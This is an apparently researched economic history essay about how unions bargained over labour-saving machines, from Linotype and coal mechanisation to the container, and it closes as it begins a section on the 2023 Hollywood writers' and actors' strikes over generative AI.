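Barnett's other cases support his view. In 1899 the Chicago stonecutters refused to work in any yard that used a stone-planer, a machine that did the work of seven or eight men. Every planer in the city stopped on 1 June and stayed idle until after a building-trades strike the following year. But where stonecutters resisted the planer, employers moved work to non-union plants or hired non-union men. By 1915 planers and other new tools had probably displaced half the trade. Concrete and terra cotta were also taking business from stone, so the union could not have saved all these jobs. Barnett criticized it for making no use of the delay it won.

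The glass bottle blowers had no such choice when the fully automatic Owens machine arrived in the following decade. Its speed did not depend on who tended it, and a skilled blower cost three or four times as much as a laborer, so the union did not ask for the jobs tending it. Unions can therefore reserve a machine for craft workers much more easily when it still needs some of their skill.

### A job for life in New York

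By the 1960s newspapers could set type with computers, and now the Linotype operators' skill was outdated. In New York the operators kept the new equipment out for about a decade. The New York Times had hoped to start computerizing in 1964. But *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, whose title describes another of the printers' terms, reports that the city's publishers bargained away the right to new automation in 1965. This followed a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963.

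The local union was willing to consent to new machines if it was paid. When the New York Post tried to install a computer, the union's leader, Bertram Powers, demanded half of the savings in wages. Time's *Unions* reports that the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the paper was in financial trouble and got rid of the computer. In the bargaining model, an employer is still better off paying a high price than going without the machine. Schiff's refusal suggests that her paper did not expect to gain much from the computer, or that she thought she could get better terms by waiting.

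Waiting helped the publishers. In May 1974 the printers struck the Daily News and discovered that it could print two million papers a day without them. Powers nevertheless won a contract from the Times and the Daily News that year. It effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In return, the publishers could automate fully. The members approved the eleven-year deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*. The Times set its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978.

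The publishers paid a lot even though the union could no longer stop the Daily News, probably in part because a guarantee for particular people costs less each year as they leave. If 5 percent of the 1,785 had left each year, about 1,000 would have remained after eleven years and fewer than 400 after thirty. The publishers would not have had to replace anyone who left, so they would have kept the savings from automation permanently while the cost of the guarantee eventually fell to nothing.

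### A royalty on every ton of coal

John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, actively wanted the mines to mechanize, because coal was losing customers to oil and he had concluded that miners could earn good wages only if each of them produced much more. According to *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024), the union decided in the late 1940s to use its power to reorganize the industry, knowing that mechanization would close the less efficient mines and leave fewer miners at higher pay. The big coal companies formed an association to bargain with the union. The 1950 contract rested on an understanding that the union would not resist machines and would get a share of the proceeds.

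Much of that share came as a royalty on each ton of coal, which mine operators paid into the union's welfare and retirement funds. The royalty started at 5 cents in 1946, according to National HistoryDay's *Krug-Lewis Agreement*. The New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike* reported that the 1950 settlement, which ended a strike by 370,000 miners, raised the royalty from 20 to 30 cents and added 70 cents to the daily wage. A later contract raised the royalty to 40 cents.

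A levy on output suits a union that expects to shrink. At 30 cents a ton, a mine that digs 1,000 tons a day pays $300 whether it employs 150 miners or 75. Replacing miners with machines therefore does not reduce the fund's income, and the royalty per working miner rises as the workforce falls. But the income depends on how much coal the mines sell, which a union cannot control. The royalty also gave the union no financial reason to defend the number of jobs.

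Soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 people in 1950 and about 169,000 in 1960. Daily pay for those who remained rose from $14.75 in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor’s Social Contract*, while production fell by 20 percent over the decade. Even at the 1958 rate, the miners of 1960 would together have earned about a third less per working day than the miners of 1950, before adjusting for inflation.

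The contract did not cause all of these losses. If output per miner had stayed constant, the 20 percent fall in production would have eliminated about 83,000 jobs, roughly a third of those lost. Coal Age's *1950s* (2012) suggests that the union also contributed to that fall, because frequent strikes in the late 1940s made coal supplies unreliable and helped oil and gas take coal's customers. The other two-thirds of the losses came from higher output per miner, as machines spread and inefficient mines closed. Some operators would have mechanized whatever the union did. Still, the industry ended up with fewer miners at higher wages, as Lewis had intended.

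### Theater musicians and film sound

In 1926 American theaters employed 22,000 musicians to accompany silent films. They made up almost a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians and were its most powerful group. That year Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronized a phonograph disk with the film.

Theaters saved a great deal of money by replacing orchestras with sound equipment. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, put the cost of a 15-piece orchestra at $46,800 a year, without the conductor, and the cost of sound equipment for a large theater at $15,000 or less. A theater could recover the price of the equipment in about four months, leaving aside running costs. Existing contracts kept some orchestras in place for a few years, but some theaters paid the union to end their contracts early. Theaters employed over 19,000 musicians in 1929, fewer than 14,000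 a year later and about 4,100 by 1950.

A strike in the theaters was useless once films came with their own music. By 1931 the union's president, Joseph Weber, admitted that his members could not close a single theater by walking out. The musicians who recorded the soundtracks had much more leverage, but there were only about 200 of these jobs, which paid $500 a week. The St. Louis local and others wanted the union to forbid recording altogether. Weber thought the studios would respond by offering the players annual salaries to leave the union, and delegates at the 1928 and 1929 conventions sided with him.

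Weber chose to appeal to the public. The union's advertisements, which ran in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, ridiculed "canned music" as a threat to culture and said little about jobs. The union also founded a Music Defense League, which more than three million people joined by signing a coupon. The campaign cost nearly a million dollars over two years.

Leiter credits the league with slowing job losses a little, but theater employment fell so fast that any effect must have been small. The coupons were free to sign and didn't commit signers to anything, so theater owners had no reason to worry about filmgoers who preferred an orchestra but bought tickets anyway.

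### The recording ban

James Caesar Petrillo, who led the Chicago local, had argued since 1929 that musicians were unlike other displaced workers because they made the product that replaced them. Icemen did not build refrigerators, but musicians made the records that radio stations could play instead of hiring a band. Petrillo acted on this argument after becoming the union's national president in 1940.

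The union had already had some success with radio. In 1937 a group of network-affiliated stations agreed to spend an extra $1.5 million a year on live music, twice what they had spent before, according to Wald, in *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*. But a 1940 court decision held that performers lost control of a recording once it was sold. The union could not stop stations from playing records, so on 1 August 1942 Petrillo banned its members from making any recordings.

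*The Silence Was Deafening*, by the union lawyer Mars (2016), describes the pressure Petrillo withstood to end the ban. The country was at war, and more than 70 percent of Gallup poll respondents wanted the ban to end. The Justice Department sued under the antitrust laws and lost, because the courts considered the ban a labor dispute. Petrillo refused to comply when the National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work, and refused again when President Roosevelt personally asked him to in October 1944.

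The record companies gave way because they were competing with one another. They had stockpiled recordings before the ban, but Decca had fewer than its larger rivals and settled first. RCA and Columbia then lost market share to companies that could make new records, and they signed in November 1944. Like the Nottinghamshire hosiers, the companies could not stay united when one of them could profit by acting alone.

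Companies now paid a fee on each record into a fund that the union controlled. Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that the fee started at a quarter of a cent. More than 600 employers eventually contributed. Over its life, the fund collected about $4.5 million and paid it as wages to 45,000 musicians, an average of about $100 each, mostly for free concerts in places such as parks and hospitals.

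Congress objected to a union having that much money to spend as it liked. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it a crime for a union to collect money from employers for work that nobody performed, which ended the fund. Petrillo called a second ban in 1948, which lasted almost a year and produced a new trust fund. This one met the act's requirements because employers and the union ran it jointly. The Chicago broadcaster WTTW estimates that the new fund has since paid for some $300 million worth of free concerts.

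Weber had feared in 1929 that the companies would hire musicians away from the union. By 1942 this was harder, because musicians had no other union to join. When a rival federation courted a competing musicians' union in Chicago in 1937, Petrillo waived his local's $100 joining fee and took in almost all of that union's members. The companies could still record singers, and Mars thinks the ban helped singers such as Frank Sinatra to replace the big bands. If so, some of the musicians who stopped recording lost their audience to those singers.

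### Wapping

The printers at Rupert Murdoch's London newspapers seemed to be in an even stronger position. Their two main unions decided who filled each vacancy and how many people worked each shift. A paper that fails to come out loses that day's sales for good, so even a short strike was expensive.

Murdoch's company, News International, fitted out a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists could enter their articles directly into the computer system. The company told the print unions that the plant was mainly for a new evening paper. It was secretly negotiating with the electricians' union, whose members were installing the equipment and would soon run the presses. Labour Affairs' *The Wapping Dispute* (2018) says 670 printers at Wapping could produce what had previously taken 6,800.

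The printers went on strike on 24 January 1986, after Murdoch refused to withdraw demands that included an end to strikes and full management control of staffing. The company dismissed all 5,500 strikers the next day and produced the papers at Wapping without them.

Other workers could still have stopped the papers. But most journalists accepted £2,000 and free private health insurance to move to the new plant, under threat of dismissal. The railway unions had promised to help, but the company switched from trains to lorries run by TNT, which History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011) describes as a non-union firm. The larger print union, SOGAT, also had members at the wholesalers who supplied newsagents. Some of them, especially in Liverpool and Glasgow, refused to handle Murdoch's papers, but many branches elsewhere kept handling them. This kind of sympathy action had recently become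 unlawful, and in February the High Court seized SOGAT's assets. The union called off the boycott in May.

The printers had given these other groups little reason to help. A print union had taken members from the electricians, and printers had kept producing the Sun during a journalists' strike the year before. But even without a grudge, a union may take work that another union wants to withhold because it wants the jobs, as building trades unions now want the jobs that come with data centers.

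Blissett argues in *Fatally Divided?*, drawing on interviews with union officials and managers, that the printers could have won, though several historians think otherwise. In early September 1985 someone smuggled a trial newspaper out of Wapping, which proved that the electricians were running the presses. The plant was not yet ready to replace the old plants, and Murdoch was short of money after buying Twentieth Century Fox. Managers told Blissett that a strike then would have forced the company to recognize the print unions at Wapping and move some of their members there. But the Sun's largest print group did not call for a strike, and another group voted against a 24-hour stoppage by 520 to 306.

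Blissett blames much of this hesitation on personal feuds within and between the unions. That may be right, though nobody can test what Murdoch would have conceded. Even Blissett thinks a successful strike would have left the new technology in place and cost many jobs. The printers had leverage only while Murdoch needed the old presses, and by January Wapping was ready and they no longer did the work they were trying to stop.

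Money also ran out. SOGAT asked all its members to pay an extra 58 pence a week for six months to support the strikers, but the members rejected the levy by 51,187 votes to 44,265. The dispute ended in February 1987 with compensation for the dismissed printers but no union recognition. The electricians' union never got a recognition agreement either. Most other national newspapers soon stopped recognizing the print unions, moved to new plants and cut thousands of jobs.

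### Who the deals protected

Barnett noticed that a union facing a new machine wants both to keep its members from losing their trade and to protect the wages and hours of those who still have work, and that these aims can conflict. He thought unions would usually put wages and hours first. Retraining displaced workers, for example, can help them compete for the remaining jobs, which hurts the people already in those jobs.

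The Linotype rule helped journeymen who could learn the keyboard, but it did little for older compositors and held back apprentices by design. Women made up about 15 percent of American printers and compositors in 1900 but only about 5 percent of machine typesetters in 1904. *Defending "The Art Preservative"* describes how men in the printing unions defended typesetting as a masculine craft when the machines arrived. But Barnett gives evidence that non-union offices also preferred trained printers, which suggests the union was not the only reason so few women got these jobs.

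The New York guarantee kept a fixed group of printers employed as typesetting disappeared, but it did nothing for people who might have become printers later. This is unsurprising, since only existing members voted on the contract. The coal agreement was harsher because many existing miners also lost their jobs. It mainly benefited the miners who kept working and those who drew on the welfare and retirement funds.

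Petrillo's fund was the most serious attempt to support a whole occupation, but the musicians who made the records resented it. In *Another Take on James Petrillo*, the session guitarist Berliner (2016) argues that recording musicians lost about a third of the 1940s to the two recording bans, and that their royalties then went to other people, most of whom earned their living outside music. In 1955 the fund divided about $2 million among 179,000 recipients, an average of $11.60 each. Recording musicians in Los Angeles formed a rival guild, which took over bargaining for musicians in television in 1958. To win them back, the union agreed in 1961 that half of the money would go to the musicians who had played on the records.

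## Dockworkers and the shipping container, 1960 to the present

Dockworkers had a much stronger position against the shipping container than the theater musicians or the New York printers had against their machines. A theater could replace its musicians with sound equipment, and a newspaper could train someone else to set type, but in 1960 nearly every cargo ship on the US Pacific coast depended on members of one union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU). That year its president, Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers mechanize in return for a $29 million fund. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), resisted longer and won a fee on containers that its members still collect.

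### Loading a ship by hand

In the 1950s most ships carried loose cargo, known as break bulk. The economic historian Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, gives barrels of chemicals, bales of cotton and wooden crates of machinery as examples. Longshoremen moved each item across the pier, built it into a load on a pallet or in a sling, and hooked the load to a winch. Longshoremen in the hold then took the load apart and stowed it piece by piece. At the destination, other longshoremen reversed the process.

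In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who had given up his trucking company to go into shipping, sent 58 truck-sized metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the Ideal-X. A crane lifted the boxes aboard already packed. McLean's staff calculated that loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton, while loading the Ideal-X cost less than 16 cents a ton. These figures exclude the cost of packing the boxes, so the saving over the whole journey was smaller. *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2016) reports that dock labor handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour by about 1970.

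Somebody still had to pack the containers, but they could now do it at a factory or an inland warehouse, where the dockworkers' unions often had no members.

The docks were a chokepoint because a ship earns nothing while it waits in port. Owners couldn't easily divert ships to another port on the Pacific coast either, because a dispute in San Francisco could also close Los Angeles. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union bargaining, had ruled in 1938 that the whole coast was a single bargaining unit. Longshoremen got their work through hiring halls that the union helped run, which gave them a strong reason to stay loyal to it. The docks are still a chokepoint. According to the sociologist Fox-Hodess, Los Angeles and Long Beach together handle about 40 percent of US container traffic.

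### What the union gave up in 1960

West Coast longshoremen had won work rules that made jobs take longer and require more workers. Employers had complained about these rules for years. In 1959 they put up $1.5 million for a one-year trial while they and the union worked out a permanent arrangement, and on 18 October 1960 the two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) describes the old rules, and the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gives the new ones:

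| Work rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sling loads | A limit of 2,100 pounds on many goods | The limit applies only to loads that longshoremen build under the old conditions |
| Multiple handling | Longshoremen set cargo down on the pier and moved it to another pallet before loading | Palletized cargo can go straight from truck to ship |
| Men in the hold | Eight, with four working while four rested | Four when machines do the handling, six to unload by hand, eight to load by hand |

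Another clause covered machines not yet in use. An employer who wanted to use a new method had to discuss the number of workers with the union. If they could not agree, the employer's number took effect immediately and the grievance procedure settled the dispute later. This was probably worth more to employers than any change in the table, because it let them bring in container cranes without first agreeing with the union on how many workers each one needed.

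The union kept its ban on "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload on an individual worker. Higher output from machinery or a better-organized workforce did not count as speed-up. Longshoremen could stop work only over a genuine health or safety problem. If workers at a port struck in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, roughly one day's share of their annual payment.

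### What the employers paid

The employers contributed $5 million a year for five and a half years, in addition to the original $1.5 million. Union and employer trustees controlled the fund jointly, which made the promise more credible than one that depended on each employer's goodwill.

Part of the money backed a guarantee of weekly pay, set at 35 hours according to passages from Levinson's *The Box* (2006), a history of the container, that Econlib reproduces. The guarantee covered only hours lost to mechanization or the new rules, not hours lost to slow trade. If the fund ran short, all benefits would shrink in proportion. The settlement also prohibited laying off fully registered men because of higher productivity.

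The rest went mainly to older men. A longshoreman with at least 25 years' service who retired at 65 received $7,920, about 70 weeks' base pay, on top of his pension. A man who left at 62 could instead draw the same amount in monthly payments of $220 until he was 65. The fund also paid death and disability benefits.

Only fully registered longshoremen and clerks, the "A men", qualified for payments from the fund. The "B men", who were on probation and worked only when there were not enough A men, received nothing, although the new rules affected their jobs too. Anyone who joined the industry later was also permanently ineligible for the guarantee. A union spokesman explained that these workers "will not have given up anything".

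### A cheap buyout

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved shippers and the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The estimate is rough, but we can use it to test the earlier result that a buyout is possible when employers gain more from a machine than workers lose.

The employers' side gained about $36 million a year. The workers' loss is harder to estimate, so the following figure is deliberately high. The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. If all 5,000 jobs had disappeared in 1960 and none of the men had ever found other work, they would have lost about $30 million a year in base pay. Overtime would bring that closer to $36 million. But the decline took 17 years and came mainly through retirement and restricted hiring, so the real loss must have been much smaller.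 The employers' gain therefore comfortably exceeded the workers' loss, which is the condition for a buyout.

Employers paid a low price, about 15 percent of the estimated savings. The deal would have been worth it to them even if they thought the union had only a one-in-seven chance of keeping its rules, and a union that could close every port on the coast surely had a better chance than that. The fund's $5 million a year came to about $300 per worker across the whole workforce, less than three weeks' base pay.

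Some of the savings went to customers, so the employers who paid into the fund did not keep all $200 million. The ban on layoffs also removed much of what A men stood to lose, so they needed less money to give up the work rules. Nobody in 1960 knew what those rules were worth. Productivity rose most in the late 1960s, when containers spread, and by then the union had already given up its right to obstruct them.

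For the men it covered, the agreement mostly worked. According to a retrospective quoted in Air Freight News, written more than five years after the plan ended, nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen. The work also became less exhausting, which is partly why the union was pressing employers for more machines by 1963. Levinson credits the agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports. Trade later grew so much that the ILWU's 2022 contract talks covered about 22,000 dockworkers, nearly twice the 1975 workforce.

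### The members' revolt and the 1971 strike

More than a third of the members had voted against the agreement, and younger men were especially critical. Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco longshoreman and well-known writer, said his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited from an earlier one. The agreement treated those conditions as the property of the men who happened to hold full registration in 1960.

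By the end of the decade, longshoremen were losing pier work to inland warehouses, whose workers often belonged to the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. The agreement had not provided for this. In 1969 the employers agreed that ILWU members would pack and unpack some containers at stations on or near the docks. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*, the vast majority of the containers that ILWU members handled came fully packed from the cargo's point of origin, and the arrangement did not cover those.

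Employers also wanted skilled operators to work for them permanently as "steady men", without going back to the hiring hall for each job. This threatened the hall, because a crane driver with a permanent employer has less reason to care about the union than one who depends on its dispatcher.

About 15,000 longshoremen struck on 1 July 1971, in the first coastwide stoppage since 1948. President Nixon obtained an injunction that sent them back to work in October, but they walked out again in January. The two walkouts closed the ports for 134 days in all. The employers finally agreed to guarantee 36 hours' pay a week to A men and 18 hours' to B men, and to pay $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

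Including the B men was an improvement on 1960. But the employers' liability for the guarantee was $5.2 million a year, hardly more than their annual payment 11 years earlier, though containers had made longshoremen far more productive since then. A federal pay board then cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42 cents, and a judge struck down the container payment in May 1972. An arbitrator let the employers keep steady men but limited how many days a month each could work for them.

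The union could still shut the ports in 1971, but employers had already bought the ships and the cranes. It therefore bargained over other terms, since it could not realistically demand a return to loading by hand.

### Guaranteed income on the East Coast

Late in 1958, the ILA's New York members refused to handle containers that non-members had packed elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1972). Employers ended the ban by promising that containers would eliminate no jobs during the existing contract. In November 1960, a month after the West Coast agreement, an arbitration board ordered employers to pay a royalty on containers that outsiders packed or unpacked away from the pier. The royalty ranged from 35 cents a ton on ordinary ships to $1 a ton on ships largely fitted for containers.

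The ILA kept its standard gang of 20 men for much longer. In 1962 employers wanted to cut it to between 8 and 16, and the union struck for 39 days rather than accept. After a government study and another strike, a settlement in early 1965 reduced the gang to 18 in 1966 and 17 in 1967. In exchange, eligible New York longshoremen got a guarantee of 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. In 1969, after a two-month strike, the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year.

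The ILA's terms were much better than the ILWU's, even though the ILWU accepted a larger change in its work rules. They were also expensive to maintain. Levinson reports that in 2005 a tax on containers was still paying for guarantees to New York longshoremen whom the container had supposedly displaced. An older National Academies report found that gangs in ILA ports were two to three times as large as in most of the world, so terminal operators lost much of what they should have saved.

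Employers outside New York said they could not afford a 2,080-hour guarantee, and dockworkers at several ports settled for less. The union worried that cargo would move to whichever port had the weakest terms, so it kept demanding one contract for the whole coast.

### The container royalty

The royalty outlasted the guarantee. Employers added a second dollar a ton in 1971 and a third in 1977. The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract*, which runs from 2024 to 2030, still requires all three. Two fund annual cash payments to eligible dockworkers, and the other helps fund health care.

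Like the miners' royalty on coal, this levy brings in money however few workers the employers need. Unlike the West Coast fund, it can also benefit people hired decades after 1960. The ILWU sold its rules once, to benefit the men who then held full registration, while the ILA in effect got a permanent share of container traffic, which gave later members a reason to defend it. In 2012, according to Capital & Main's *New Longshore Contract*, the royalty was the main obstacle to a new contract, and dockworkers were ready to strike over it.

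But a levy also gives shipping lines a reason to go elsewhere. By the 2010s the royalties and related charges came to $5.10 a ton. The union and the employers agreed to cut the total to 55 cents from 2015 for Caribbean trade through southern ports, because the full charge made it hard for carriers using ILA labor to compete.

In *Inside the Box*, a history of the ILA based on archives, Horning (2026) argues that control of the East Coast ports gave the union considerable political and economic power. In Horning's account, the union was unable or unwilling to use this power for wider labor solidarity and instead tied its members more closely to American capital. The royalty fits this description fairly well, because a union that earns money from each ton of containerized cargo has an interest in more of it.

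### The 50-mile rule

The ILA also tried to keep the work of packing containers. In the 1968–69 negotiations, it won the right to pack and unpack containers within 50 miles of the port if they combined goods from several owners. A manufacturer could still send a full container of its own products. Under the Rules on Containers that followed, a shipping line that let other workers do the ILA's packing owed $1,000 in damages per container.

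Warehouse and trucking companies challenged the rules. American labor law forbids a union to make an employer boycott another business, but lets it protect work its members have traditionally done. The dispute was therefore over how to define the work. The National Labor Relations Board defined it as packing containers at inland warehouses, which longshoremen had never done. In the union's view, the work was moving cargo piece by piece between land transport and ships, which longshoremen had always done until containers shifted that work inland.

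The Supreme Court ruled in 1980, by five votes to four, that the board had defined the work too narrowly and should start from what longshoremen did before the container. In 1985 it upheld the rules by six votes to three. It rejected the argument that a union cannot preserve work that a new technology has made unnecessary, reasoning that unions make such agreements because innovation threatens their members' work.

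This was an unusually clear legal victory for workers against a technology, but it came late and did not last. In 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, found that the rules discriminated unlawfully against some shippers, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The current contract keeps fragments of the rules. They never covered the full containers that manufacturers packed themselves.

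### London and Felixstowe

British dockers had stronger legal protection than members of either American union. Under the National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947, only registered dockers could do dock work in the ports it covered. Boards with equal numbers of union and employer representatives controlled hiring and dismissal. By the early 1970s a registered docker effectively had a job for life.

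But the Scheme did not cover Felixstowe, on the Suffolk coast, which had been too small in 1947 to be worth including. Felixstowe opened a container terminal in 1967. The Port of London had built its own modern terminal at Tilbury, down the Thames from the old docks, but the dockers' union refused to handle most container ships there from early 1968 until 1970 while it negotiated over pay and jobs. Shipping lines used Felixstowe and ports on the European mainland instead. Felixstowe later became Britain's largest container port.

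London's dockers also tried to claim the work of packing containers. In 1972 they picketed inland container depots, and a court jailed five of their shop stewards for defying an order to stop. Strikes spread across the country, and the men were free within a week. A national dock strike then won stronger guarantees against redundancy, but the packing stayed mostly inland. The last of London's old upriver docks closed to commercial ships in 1981. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the National Dock Labour Scheme, which by then covered only about 9,400 dockers.

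The old docks probably closed less because of the Scheme than because container ships needed deep water and a large open yard, which the upriver docks lacked. San Francisco lost cargo to Oakland for similar reasons, though both ports used ILWU labor. Tilbury is better evidence that union resistance mattered, because it had the water, the space and the cranes, and still lost business while the union kept ships away. Like the croppers of Yorkshire, London's dockers could stop machines in their own workplaces but not in competing ones. The ILWU had less of this problem because its contract covered the whole coast.

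### The strike of October 2024

Containers had become standard long before the ILA's next major fight over technology, which was about who operates the cranes and vehicles that move them. The union's president, Harold Daggett, told 1,600 delegates in July 2023 that dockworkers around the world would fight automation together. S&P Global (2023) noted that the union's contract already banned fully automated terminals and equipment. The next dispute would be about semi-automation, in which machines do most of the work and people do the rest.

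About 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas stopped work on 1 October 2024. Presidents had repeatedly used the Taft-Hartley Act to get injunctions against East Coast dock strikes, but President Biden said he would not. The strike ended after three days with an agreement on wages and an extension of the old contract to 15 January, but automation remained unresolved. In November the union broke off talks because employers had proposed language allowing semi-automated equipment, according to *Zero automation tolerance* (Angell 2024). President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union in December.

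The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, and nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it the next month. Top pay will rise from $39 an hour to $63 over six years, according to Fortune (2025). The contract has several provisions on technology:

- It bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction".
- It bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that lift containers on and off ships.
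- Operators may install new remotely operated yard cranes, which stack containers on land, but a union member must control each crane's vertical and horizontal movement. There must be at least one operator per crane whenever the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time.
- Before buying other new technology, an employer must notify the union and negotiate for up to 120 days over staffing and worker protections. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final.
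- An employer who breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day. If it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labor.

Daggett said the contract gave members "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. That is too strong. The union had earlier said it would accept no semi-automation, but the contract permits more yard cranes, and its arbitration clause means the union cannot simply veto a machine that still involves a person. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says Virginia's port plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. It also says employers will add a job for each existing crane, but the contract does not change staffing on rail-mounted cranes already in use, so any such jobs must come from local agreements.

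The rule on operators is a serious restriction because remote cranes save labor largely by letting one person supervise several of them. If each crane needs its own operator at busy times, the employer can still pack containers more tightly into the yard but loses much of the saving in wages. The ILA has therefore made this technology much less useful for replacing its members.

### The campaign abroad

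A ban in American ports does not stop automation elsewhere, so Daggett has tried to extend the campaign to other countries. In November 2025 dockworkers' unions from many countries met in Lisbon for a conference against port automation. Daggett proposes that if a company automates a terminal in one country, dockworkers in others refuse to handle its ships.

Joint action by dockworkers' unions across countries would deal with the weakness that ruined London's dockers, because an employer could not escape simply by moving to another port. But it is very hard to organize, since each union would have to give up pay, and perhaps break its own country's law, to protect jobs abroad. This is the collective action problem again, now between unions, and there is no hiring hall to reward those that take part.

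In the United States, the 2025 contract bars ordinary strikes until the end of September 2030. Its scheduled raises continue, and top pay reached $54 an hour in October 2026.

### Do union ports automate less?

American ports use less automation than many large foreign ones. The GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's auditing agency, found that the ten largest US container ports all use some automation, such as gates that identify trucks, but only four use automated equipment to move cargo. The GAO gave several reasons why the foreign ports it studied were more automated, including their larger volumes of containers. One of its officials told SupplyChainBrain that labor agreements are a "huge part" of the decision whether to automate, but many other things matter.

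Dockworkers' unions have agreed to different terms on automation, so the presence of a union does not explain very well which ports automate. Rotterdam's dockers are unionized, and the port has had automated terminals since 1993. CBS News counts only three fully automated terminals in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where the ILWU represents the dockworkers. The ILWU let employers automate in its 2008 contract in exchange for maintenance work on the new machines, while the ILA's contract bans full automation.

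The ILWU later found it hard to reverse its acceptance of automation. In 2019 it fought a permit that one Los Angeles terminal needed for driverless equipment, but the terminal automated anyway. During the dispute, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) argued that the union had accepted automation in successive contracts, going back to the 1960 agreement, and that technology let ports grow to everyone's benefit.

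Employers and the union disagree about what happened to jobs. The employers' association commissioned a 2022 study by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, which found that paid hours at two automated terminals had grown by 31.5 percent since they automated, more than twice as fast as at the ports' other terminals. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study commissioned by the ILWU found that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs. Both could be right, because an automated terminal can use less labor per container and still need more hours if it handles more containers. Some of that cargo may have come from neighboring terminals. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also warns that growth or decline in trade can outweigh automation's effect on jobs.

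### Is automation worth much to the employers?

The case that automation makes ports more productive is weaker than its supporters suggest. Some ports told the GAO that automation improved safety and efficiency, but at one port the automated equipment worked more slowly than conventional machines. McKinsey's *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) found that operating costs at automated ports fell by 15 to 35 percent, but productivity also fell by 7 to 15 percent. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones.

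Critics of the unions point to American ports' poor international rankings. American Action Forum's *The U.S. Port Competition Problem* reports that only eight were among the world's 100 most efficient in 2023. But the highest-ranked of the eight was Charleston, an ILA port where full automation is banned. In the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023), people in the industry in Los Angeles and Long Beach suggested longer opening hours, inland ports, better training and standardized infrastructure as alternatives to automation.

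This evidence suggests that the ILA may deserve less credit for keeping full automation out. An employer who expects a large investment to bring lower wage bills but slower cranes may not fight very hard for the right to automate. Labor costs and a shortage of land still give some operators a good reason to automate, as the terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach show. But the container cut the cost of loading a ship so much that no dockworkers' union kept it out for long, and robot cranes have not yet offered employers a comparable gain.

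## Hollywood writers and actors bargain over generative AI, 2023 to 2026

When Hollywood's writers went on strike on 2 May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and very few of them had lost a job to it. They and the actors who joined them in July were bargaining over what generative AI might do later, whereas the theater musicians of the 1920s had faced a machine that already worked. Like the American printers who claimed the job of operating the Linotype before it spread, the writers and actors still did all the work that AI might take over, so they could still withhold it.

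### What gave the unions leverage

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Apple and the other big studios. These companies use union writers and actors for nearly all the scripted films and series they make in the United States, so they had no pool of experienced replacements to hire from. There were only about 11,500 writers, but they could halt production because actors, crews and drivers have no work without scripts.

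Both unions could hold their members together. By 2026, a writer who earned $46,759 a year under the WGA's contract qualified for the union's health plan, although it took earnings of nearly $190,000 to cover the average cost of that coverage, according to the WGA. Residuals, the payments for reusing a show, came to $87,546 over three years for a one-hour episode on Netflix. The WGA also decides who gets screen credit. Writers can get these benefits only by working under the contract, so the benefits are selective incentives to stay in the unionized part of the industry. They do not directly reward picketing, but both unions forbid members to work for a company the union is striking against.

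A writers' strike alone takes time to hurt studios, because they can keep filming scripts they already have. They lost that option in July, when the actors also went on strike. It was the industry's first double strike since 1960, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With 78% in Favor*. About seven in ten Americans told Gallup that August that they sided with the writers over the studios, whereas the musicians' recording ban had been unpopular.

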